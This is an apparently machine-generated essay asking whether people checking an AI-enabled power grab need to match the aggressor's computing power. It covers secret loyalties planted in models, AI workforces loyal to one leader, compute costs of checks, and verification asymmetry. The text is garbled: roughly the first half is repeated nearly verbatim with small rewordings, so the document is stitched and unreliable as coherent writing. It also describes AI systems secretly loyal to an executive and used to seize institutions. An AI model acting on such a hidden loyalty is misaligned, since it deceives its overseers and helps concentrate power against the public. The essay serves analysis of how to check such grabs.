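# Whether Checking an AI-Enabled Power Grab Requires Matching the Aggressor's Compute

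## Power grabs with AI, the acts that check them, and what matching compute means

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group relies on artificial intelligence to seize or entrench power illegitimately. The target may be a company, a ministry, a state or more. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term for actors who use AI to take control of existing institutions. It treats separately two other routes to concentrated power: growing so rich that institutions stop mattering, and eroding other people's ability to tell what is going on. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts Max Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power becomes entrenched once nobody else can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

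Taking over a country has always required many helpers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The paper argues that AI could do the helpers' work instead. AI runs on computer chips, so the aggressor (whoever attempts the power grab) would rely on computing power instead of having to win people over.

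A checker is any person or institution that exposes, audits, documents, challenges or resists an attempted power grab with AI, such as a reporter, an auditor, a court, an official or a citizen. Does a checker need about as much computing power as the aggressor, or is a small fraction enough?

### Three ways AI changes the odds

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 about AI that surpasses top human experts in skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They name three risk factors.

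One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A dictator today still depends on soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order, drag their feet or talk to a journalist. An AI workforce might do none of that. The authors expect considerable pressure for AI systems to follow the law, especially in armies, and don't assume that the systems will obey leaders blindly by default. They worry about cases where it is unclear what a system should obey. In one of their scenarios, a military under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

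Another is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have AI systems do the tampering so that no engineer learns of it. Each compromised generation of models can then build the same loyalty into the next, until the army buys a model that has it. Forethought concedes that the deceptions researchers could train into models in 2025 were basic and easy to discover, and that detection will also improve. Auditors might still miss a secret loyalty, either because their own AI is weaker than the company's or because they don't get enough access to the model's internals and training data. More computing power may help if their AI is too weak, but it won't give them that access.

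The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The authors think rival actors could keep each other in check if everyone had these capabilities, so the danger comes from unequal access. They expect access to become more unequal both between AI projects, as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development, and within each project, where a chief executive can demand unrestricted use of a model that ordinary staff are not allowed to use. A small group could also hide how good its models are.

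The factors reinforce each other. In a fictional scenario set in 2030, the head of a centralised US project replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every successor. The military then buys drones and networks that are secretly loyal to him. Outside bodies test the systems rigorously but miss the loyalty because the project's capabilities have surpassed everyone else's.

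The three factors pose different problems for anyone trying to check a power grab. Loyal AI workforces replace the people who would have refused orders or leaked information, which leaves few or no witnesses. They also weaken strikes and civil disobedience. Secret loyalties are a problem for auditors. Exclusive access is the most directly related of the three to computing power.

### Compute, models and open weights

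Compute is the computing work that goes into AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations, money, or tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Developers use compute for training and inference. Training uses vast amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or work through a large set of documents.

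Training a model takes far more computation than using one to read a document. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for every parameter in use. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them, according to NVIDIA, so each token takes around 208 billion operations. A hundred-page document of 50,000 words is about 67,000 tokens, which take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to read. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the training of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 400 million times as many.

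Kimi K3 has open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. The checker can therefore use the model without paying to train it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Running Kimi K3 still takes a lot of compute. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a note from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight comparable ones from AMD.

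A newspaper might rent eight B300 chips for a week, but it couldn't rent as much compute as the largest developers have. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if each B300 did the work of ten H100s, that would be more than 20,000 times the newspaper's compute. An aggressor inside such a company would not have the whole fleet available, since OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research (including training) and serving around a billion users.

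Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so no single AI company has more compute than everyone else combined. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Checkers such as newsrooms and courts don't own this compute, but they could plausibly match an AI company if one or two of these five lent them their machines. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, some of the same firms could also check a tenant by cutting it off, which takes no compute. Whether they would help in either way depends on their allegiance.

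Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concludes that open weights help somewhat against concentrated power but mostly shift it towards whoever has the most chips. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a stake in the answer. The investor David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks may well be right, but that would not give anyone more chips.

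### Five acts of checking

Checking covers several different acts, and they don't succeed or fail in the same way.

Exposing means telling people about conduct that the aggressor wants hidden. It succeeds when the people who can act on the account hear it and believe it.

Auditing means examining a system or an organisation to learn whether it does what its owner claims. A good audit finds real faults and also clears systems that have none. An auditor who declares every model secretly loyal will catch all the secretly loyal ones, but is useless because the verdict doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

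Documenting means making a record that a hostile expert can't explain away later, when the aggressor denies everything. It may be years before anyone tries, so a documenter can often work slowly.

Challenging in law means asking a court or a regulator to stop, undo or punish the conduct. It succeeds if the court or regulator makes a binding decision in the checker's favour, whether or not anyone obeys it.

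Resisting an act means refusing to take part in it, obstructing it or defending against it. A soldier can refuse to fire, an engineer can patch a security hole before an intruder finds it, and a voter can remain unswayed by propaganda. Resistance succeeds if the aggressor's act fails or if the aggressor would lose too much by continuing.

Resisting differs from the other acts because it usually has to work every time and before the harm is done. A network defender needs to stop every intrusion that matters, while a reporter needs only one proven case.

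### What parity means, exactly

Let A be the compute the aggressor spends on an act, and let C(A) be the least compute needed to check that act successfully. A checker has compute parity when its compute is about equal to A. The check requires parity when the ratio C(A)/A is near 1. If the ratio is well below 1, the checker can succeed with less compute than the aggressor.

A is the compute behind one act, which may be far less than the compute in the aggressor's whole fleet. Forging a video, for example, takes a small fraction of a data centre's compute. "Least" assumes that the checker uses a sensible method, so the fact that one method uses a lot of compute doesn't prove that the task requires that much.

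How C(A) grows matters more than how large it is now, because A is growing. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. At a fourfold rise each year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. So suppose that some act costs the aggressor 1,000 units of compute today, that checking it costs 10, and that the aggressor's spending then rises to 100,000. (The constant k takes a different value in each row, chosen so that every check starts at 10 units.)

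| How the cost of the check grows | Formula | C(A) when A = 1,000 | C(A) when A = 100,000 | C(A) as a share of A, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | k | 10 | 10 | 1%, then 0.01% |
| Slower than proportional | k√A | 10 | 100 | 1%, then 0.1% |
| Proportional | kA | 10 | 1,000 | 1%, then 1% |
| Faster than proportional | kA² | 10 | 100,000 | 1%, then 100% |

Checks that look equally cheap today end up four orders of magnitude apart.

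Some checks take the same amount of work however much the aggressor spends. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model (a short code computed from the whole file) immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Anyone with the file can recompute the code later and see whether someone has altered the model since. The work depends on the size of the file, not on how much the tamperer spent. This check can't detect a secret loyalty added during training, because the original fingerprint already includes it and the codes will match.

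The work of checking can grow more slowly than A. Suppose an aggressor runs a hundred times as many AI agents and so leaves an activity log a hundred times as long. Suppose also that the checker holds an honest copy of the log, both versions carry running fingerprints, and the final fingerprints differ. The checker can find the first altered entry by comparing fingerprints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. The longer log adds about seven comparisons (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), so the work grows even more slowly than the square root in the table.

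The cost of checking rises in proportion to the aggressor's activity when someone has to review every item. If AI agents place a hundred times as many trades, a market regulator who must review each one has a hundred times as much work. Even at a constant ratio of 1%, the checker must spend ten million dollars when the aggressor spends a billion.

A check that compares every item with every other is worse, because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A platform that looks for coordinated fake accounts this way must make 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 accounts and about 5 billion for 100,000. If the aggressor's compute grows in proportion to the number of accounts, a check that began at a hundredth of that compute now has to match it. Sorting the accounts into likely groups first might make the true C(A) much lower.

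A threshold task is a check that needs a fixed amount of compute or capability, however much compute the aggressor uses. A race task is a check whose requirement grows in proportion to the aggressor's compute. If the requirement grows with the square root of the aggressor's compute, the task lies between these two, and a checker whose compute grows even modestly can treat it much like a threshold task. If the requirement grows with the square of the aggressor's compute, a checker that only matches the aggressor's growth falls behind.

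Often the same situation contains both kinds of task, and which one the checker faces depends on what it is trying to achieve. A regulator who wants to know what share of trades is manipulative, to within three percentage points, needs a random sample of about 1,070 whether the market has a hundred thousand trades or ten million. If the regulator wants to stop every manipulative trade, it has to look at all of them. Showing that a practice is widespread is then a threshold task, while preventing it is a race. (Sampling fails for rare offences. A sample of 1,070 will almost certainly miss something that happens once in 100,000 trades.)

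### Quantity and quality

The discussion so far has covered only how much compute a checker has, but a checker can also be limited by how good a model it can get. Stead and Hobbs similarly distinguish unequal access to models from unequal access to hardware. C(A) is only meaningful for a given model, though the formula doesn't show this. If the checker's best model can't recognise a hidden loyalty however long it works, no finite amount of compute will be enough. Above that minimum quality, more compute can partly make up for a weaker model, because a weaker model can sometimes succeed if given more attempts.

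For anyone with access to open weights, the quality gap is far narrower than the quantity gap. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two recent open models performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. The lag is somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates a lag of about six months, but adds a caveat about quantity, which is that people who hold the weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier company can.

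Forethought points out that companies run models internally for months before releasing them. An aggressor with exclusive access would presumably use those models, so the gap that matters is longer than the published four to seven months by an unknown amount. The published gap would be good news for checkers if the aggressor used the same closed models as the public. How much capability a gap of four months represents also depends on how fast AI is improving.

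### Does it take AI to stop AI?

That dependence on speed is central to the most direct argument for matching the aggressor, made by Cotra (2026) in *Could a company overpower nations?* Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch security holes as fast as AI discovers them. Auditors may need it once AI makes fraud subtler, faster and more common. People may need it to filter out propaganda before they see it, and police may need it to deal with drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere.

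The argument then turns to a worse case, in which AI speeds up AI research enormously. The top companies are now within a few months of each other, but in that case the same few months could become a vast difference in capability. Every other AI system might then be useless against the leader's, and people would have to rely on "*Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", with the police and army both depending on one company.

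The claim that checkers will need *some* AI is hard to dispute, and software security already supports it. The claim that they will need AI as good as the aggressor's is much stronger, and in Cotra's essay it depends on the rapid feedback loop. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, makes the stronger claim for cybersecurity, saying that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". Anthropic, which did not sign, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders even then. Its example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years of trials and manufacturing. In that case defenders lack time and factories, which matching the attacker's compute wouldn't provide.

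The opposing view is that most checks are threshold tasks, which require enough capability to do the job rather than as much as the aggressor has. A court needs to understand what an automated system did to the person suing, and a reporter needs a document and some reason to trust it. Neither job obviously gets a hundred times harder when the aggressor buys a hundred times as many chips. 80,000 Hours includes a related political argument among the objections to its own position: voters, civil society and the media have power today and will try very hard to keep it, provided they can tell what is going on.

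Most of the disagreement, I suspect a reader will find, comes from the two sides having different acts in mind.

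## Power grabs with AI, the acts that check them, and what matching compute means

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of power by one person or a small group that relies on artificial intelligence. The target may be a company, a ministry, a state or something larger. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term for actors who use AI to take control of existing institutions. It treats separately two other routes to power: growing so rich that institutions stop mattering, and weakening other people's ability to tell what is going on. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power becomes entrenched once nobody else can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

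Taking a country has always required helpers. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and argue that AI could do the helpers' work instead. AI runs on computer chips, so the aggressor (whoever attempts the power grab) would in effect buy computing power rather than win people over, as earlier plotters had to.

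A checker is anyone who exposes, audits, documents, challenges or resists an attempted power grab, such as a reporter, auditor, court, official or citizen. The question is whether a checker needs about as much computing power as the aggressor, or whether a small fraction is enough.

### Three ways AI changes the odds

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 about AI that surpasses top human experts at skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They name three risk factors.

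One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A dictator today still depends on soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order, stall or talk to a journalist. An AI workforce might do none of these things. The authors don't assume that AI systems will obey leaders blindly by default, and they expect considerable pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in armies. They worry about cases where it is unclear what the systems should obey. In one of their scenarios, a military under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

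Another is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have AI systems do the tampering so that no engineer learns of it. Compromised models can then build the same loyalty into later generations, including one that the army eventually buys. Forethought concedes that the deceptions researchers could train into models in 2025 were basic and easy to discover, and that detection will also improve. Auditors might still miss a secret loyalty, either because their own AI is weaker than the company's or because they don't get enough access to the model's internals and training data. More computing power may help if their AI is too weak, but it won't give them access.

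The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The authors think rival actors could keep each other in check if everyone had these capabilities, so the danger comes from unequal access. They expect the gap between AI projects to widen as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development. They also expect it to widen within each project, where a chief executive can demand unrestricted use of a model that ordinary staff are not allowed to use. A small group could even hide how capable its models are.

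The factors reinforce each other. In a fictional scenario that begins in 2030, the head of a centralised US project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every successor. The military then buys drones and networks that are secretly loyal to him. It tests them rigorously, but no organisation outside the project detects the loyalty, because the project's capabilities have moved ahead of everyone else's.

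The three factors pose different problems for anyone trying to check a power grab. Loyal AI workforces remove the people who would have refused or leaked, which leaves checkers without those witnesses. They also weaken strikes and civil disobedience. Secret loyalties are a problem for auditors. Exclusive access bears most directly on computing power.

### Compute, models and open weights

Compute is the computing work that goes into AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations, money, or tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates (each about three quarters of an English word). Developers use compute for training and inference. Training uses vast amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or work through a large set of documents.

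Training an AI model takes far more computation than using one to read a document. A common rule of thumb for using a model is two operations per token for every parameter in use. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them, according to NVIDIA, so each token takes around 208 billion operations. A hundred-page document of 50,000 words is about 67,000 tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to read. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the training of an earlier model in the same family, Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 400 million times as many.

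Kimi K3 has open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. The checker therefore gets the result of the training free. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", but that compute is substantial. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a note from the makers of vLLM, a program for serving models, says the easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight of AMD's MI355X.

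A newspaper might rent eight Nvidia B300 chips for a week, but it couldn't rent as much compute as the largest developers have. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by dividing a chip's peak rate of operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if each B300 did the work of ten H100s, OpenAI would have more than 20,000 times the newspaper's compute. An aggressor inside such a company would not have all of that compute available. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research, including training, and serving around a billion users.

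The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so none of them has more compute than everyone else combined. But courts and the press don't hold the rest. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Checkers could plausibly match an AI company if one or two of these five lent them their machines. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, some of the same firms could also check a tenant by cutting it off, which takes no compute. Whether they would do either depends on their allegiance.

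Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concludes that open weights help somewhat against concentrated power but mostly shift it towards whoever has the most chips. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a stake in the answer. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks may well be right, but his argument doesn't give anyone more chips.

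### Five acts of checking

Checking covers several different acts, and they don't succeed or fail in the same way.

Exposing means telling people about conduct that the aggressor wants hidden. It succeeds when the people who can act know of the conduct and believe the account.

Auditing means examining a system or an organisation to learn whether it does what its owner claims. A good audit finds real faults and clears systems that have none. An auditor who declares every model secretly loyal will catch every secretly loyal model, but the audits will be useless because they don't distinguish those models from the rest.

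Documenting means making a record that will stand up later, when the aggressor denies everything. The record succeeds if a hostile expert can't explain it away. That challenge may not come for years, so a documenter can often work slowly.

Challenging in law means asking a court or regulator to stop, undo or punish the conduct. The challenge succeeds if the court or regulator issues a binding decision in the checker's favour, whether or not anyone obeys it.

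Resisting means refusing, obstructing or defending against the aggressor's act. For example, a soldier refuses to fire, an engineer fixes a security flaw before an intruder finds it, or a voter isn't persuaded by propaganda. Resistance succeeds if the act fails or becomes too damaging to the aggressor to continue.

Resisting differs from the other checks because it usually has to work every time and before the harm happens. A network defender needs to stop every intrusion that matters, while a reporter needs only one proven case.

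### What parity means, exactly

Let A be the compute that the aggressor spends on an act, and let C(A) be the least compute needed to check that act successfully. A checker has compute parity when its compute is about equal to A. The check requires parity when the ratio C(A)/A is near 1. If the ratio is well below 1, the checker can succeed with less compute than the aggressor.

A is the compute used for one act, and the aggressor's whole fleet may be far larger. Forging a video, for example, takes a small fraction of a data centre. "Least" assumes that the checker uses a sensible method, so a method that uses a lot of compute doesn't prove that the task requires it.

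How C(A) grows matters more than how large it is now, because A is growing. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. At a fourfold rise each year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. So suppose that some act costs the aggressor 1,000 units of compute today, that checking it costs 10, and that the aggressor's spending then rises to 100,000. (The constant k differs from row to row, so that every check starts at 10 units.)

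| How the cost of the check grows | Formula | C(A) when A = 1,000 | C(A) when A = 100,000 | C(A) as a share of A, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | k | 10 | 10 | 1%, then 0.01% |
| Slower than proportional | k√A | 10 | 100 | 1%, then 0.1% |
| Proportional | kA | 10 | 1,000 | 1%, then 1% |
| Faster than proportional | kA² | 10 | 100,000 | 1%, then 100% |

Checks that look equally cheap today end up as much as four orders of magnitude apart.

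Some checks take the same amount of compute however much the aggressor spends. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model (a short code that a program computes from the whole file) immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Anyone with the file can recompute the code later and see whether someone has altered the model since. The time this takes depends on the size of the file, not on how much the tamperer spent. The check won't detect a secret loyalty introduced during training, because the original fingerprint already includes it.

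The checker's work can grow more slowly than A. Suppose an aggressor runs a hundred times as many AI agents and so leaves an activity log a hundred times as long. Suppose also that the checker holds an honest copy of the log, both versions carry running fingerprints, and their final fingerprints differ. The checker can find the first altered entry by comparing fingerprints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. The longer log adds about seven comparisons (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), so the work grows even more slowly than the square root in the table.

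When someone has to look at every item, the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of items. If AI agents place a hundred times as many trades, a market regulator who must review each trade has a hundred times as much to review. Even if checking takes only 1% of what the aggressor spends, the checker needs ten million dollars when the aggressor spends a billion.

The compute a check needs grows faster when it has to compare every pair of items. A platform that looks for coordinated fake accounts this way must make 499,500 comparisons among 1,000 accounts and about 5 billion among 100,000. In the table, growth of this kind raises the compute a check needs from a hundredth of the aggressor's to the same amount. Sorting the accounts into likely groups first might greatly reduce the true C(A).

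A threshold task is a check that needs a fixed amount of compute or capability, however much compute the aggressor uses. A race task is a check that needs compute in proportion to the aggressor's. If the compute needed grows with the square root of the aggressor's, the check falls between the two, and a checker whose compute grows at a modest pace can treat it much like a threshold task. If it grows with the square, a checker that only matches the aggressor's growth falls behind.

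Often the same situation contains both kinds of task, and which one the checker faces depends on what it is trying to achieve. A regulator who wants to know what share of trades is manipulative, to within three percentage points, needs a random sample of about 1,070 whether the market has a hundred thousand trades or ten million. If the regulator wants to stop every manipulative trade, it has to look at all of them. Showing that a practice is widespread is then a threshold task, while preventing it is a race. (Sampling fails for rare offences. A sample of 1,070 will almost certainly miss something that happens once in 100,000 trades.)

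### Quantity and quality

So far compute has meant quantity, but a checker may also lack access to a good enough model. Stead and Hobbs similarly distinguish unequal access to models from unequal access to hardware. The formula doesn't show this difference, because C(A) is defined only for a given model. If the checker's best model can't recognise a hidden loyalty however long it works, no finite amount of compute will be enough. Above that minimum quality, more compute can partly make up for a weaker model, which can sometimes succeed with more attempts.

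For anyone with access to open weights, the quality gap looks far narrower than the quantity gap. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. The current lag is somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates a lag of about six months, with the caveat that people who hold the weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier company can.

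Forethought points out that companies run models internally for months before releasing them, and an aggressor with exclusive access would presumably use those unreleased models. Checkers would then be further behind than the published lags suggest, by an unknown amount. Lags of that size would be more reassuring if the aggressor used the same closed models as the public. How much capability a four-month lag represents also depends on how fast AI is improving.

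### Does it take AI to stop AI?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) makes an argument for matching the aggressor that centres on that dependence on speed. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and Cotra argues that people will likewise increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and patch security holes fast enough. Auditors may need it once AI makes fraud subtler, faster and more frequent. People may need it to filter propaganda before it reaches them, and police may need it to deal with drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere.

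The top AI companies are within a few months of each other, but if AI comes to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. Every other AI system might then be unable to counter the leader's. If the leading system were Claude, people would have to rely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude, and the police and army would both depend on one company.

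It is hard to dispute that checkers will need *some* AI, and software security already supports this. The claim that they will need AI as good as the aggressor's is much stronger, and the worst case in Cotra's essay depends on the rapid feedback loop. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, makes the stronger claim for cybersecurity, saying that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". Anthropic, which did not sign, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, even when they have comparable models. Equal compute would not solve the problem in its biology example, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years of practical work.

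The opposing view is that most checks are threshold tasks, which require a certain level of capability but don't require matching the aggressor's. A court needs to understand what an automated system did to the person suing, and a reporter needs a document and some reason to trust it. Neither job obviously gets a hundred times harder when the aggressor buys a hundred times as many chips. 80,000 Hours lists a related political argument among the objections to its own position: voters, civil society and the media have power today and will try very hard to keep it, *if* they can tell what is going on.

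Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different acts. Cotra's examples mostly involve resisting, where the defence has to work in real time and keep working, and in those cases there does seem to be a compute race. The other side's examples involve exposing, documenting and going to court. But the political version of the argument depends heavily on its "if". 80,000 Hours itself worries that fast change will favour whoever has the best AI and the most compute. It also worries that AI advisers may subtly favour the companies that built them, in which case a reporter who reads a leak with the aggressor's own model saves compute but may miss the story.

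Cotra proposes two remedies. One would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, which would address the quality gap. The other would have them train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret retraining. Cotra says both would need a third party to verify compliance. That third party will almost certainly have less compute than the company it inspects, so the remedies can work only if auditing a leading AI company doesn't require matching its compute.

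### The argument in six premises

The case that checking a power grab costs far less than mounting one rests on these premises:

1. Judging is cheaper than producing. Confirming that an answer, a plan or a document is sound takes less compute than creating it, a gap that goes by the name of verification asymmetry.
2. Outsiders can test a system from outside. Black-box access, which means being able to put questions to a system and see its answers and nothing more, tells them enough about what it does.
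3. Checkers can gather evidence cheaply and make it credible to people who have reason to doubt it.
4. A check need not reach everyone the aggressor reaches. A propagandist may have to move millions of voters, while an exposé might only have to convince a judge or a few dozen legislators.
5. The people who do the checking can afford the compute it requires.
6. Exposure leads to restraint, the point at which other actors stop, reverse or punish the aggressor's conduct.

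The claim about judging concerns the ratio C(A)/A, whereas affordability concerns C(A) itself, so a check can easily pass on one and fail on the other. Few checks need every premise on the list. An auditor whose findings go to a single court can ignore reach, and a reporter with a leaked memo may never have to test a system. A false premise would therefore defeat only some checks. The exception is restraint, which every check except outright resistance depends on. Compute can't supply restraint, because even a checker with ten times the aggressor's chips still needs somebody to act on what it finds.

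## Whether judging a claim costs less than producing it

The first of the six premises is that judging a claim takes less work than producing it. This is true of a sudoku, which takes far longer to solve than to check. It is less obvious for rumours, since one invented in a minute may take a week to refute. Computer scientists can explain exactly why a sudoku is easy to check, and their explanation also helps with rumours.

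### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their size. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take far longer.

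Suppose an auditor knows how much money is missing from a ministry and wants to find out whether some of the payments on a list of 60 add up to exactly that amount. Trying every possible selection would mean checking 2⁶⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁸. A faster method splits the list in half and matches totals from the two halves, which takes about a billion steps, but every known method becomes infeasible once the list is long and the amounts have many digits. If a clerk claims that eleven particular payments make up the missing sum, the auditor can check the claim with ten additions.

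Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some questions finding an answer is harder than checking one. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in November 2026 a research version of Claude separated VP from VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for computing with additions and multiplications. This result doesn't settle whether P and NP differ, but it fits what theorists expected.

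Membership in NP guarantees quick checking only when the answer is "yes". If no selection of payments adds up to the missing sum, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would let the clerk prove this to the auditor in every case.

### A 270-digit number and a proof about fluids

Factoring shows how much more work it can take to produce a claim than to judge it. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number, the product of two primes that its makers kept secret. Weis (2026) factored it with Claude on 19 September and printed the two 135-digit primes in *RSA-896*. The work ran on idle GPUs, chips that also run AI models, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Eisele says it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

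Confirming the result takes one multiplication. A 64-bit processor stores each prime in seven pieces, so it needs 49 small multiplications and some additions, which take less than a millionth of a second. Thirty GPU-years is about 950 million seconds, so C(A)/A, measured in time on a chip, is around 10⁻¹⁵. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

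The check also takes little computation for larger numbers. According to Ivezic, conventional computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, a size in common use. If someone did factor it, confirming the factors would take 256 small multiplications instead of 49.

Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. This amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. A proof checker, a program that tests each line against fixed rules, then confirmed the proof. The checker's work depends on the length of the finished proof, not on how many dead ends the agents explored.

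People still have to make sure that the program checked the right statement. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it stands for. The machine check also did not settle the dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Reporters and courts investigating a power grab will mostly face questions like this, about who knew what and when.

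### Questioning a stronger party

In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions instead of reading a certificate. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with very little computing power questions the prover and then decides whether to accept the claim. An honest prover must almost always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness). Soundness makes interactive proofs attractive for checking a power grab because it holds however much compute the other side has.

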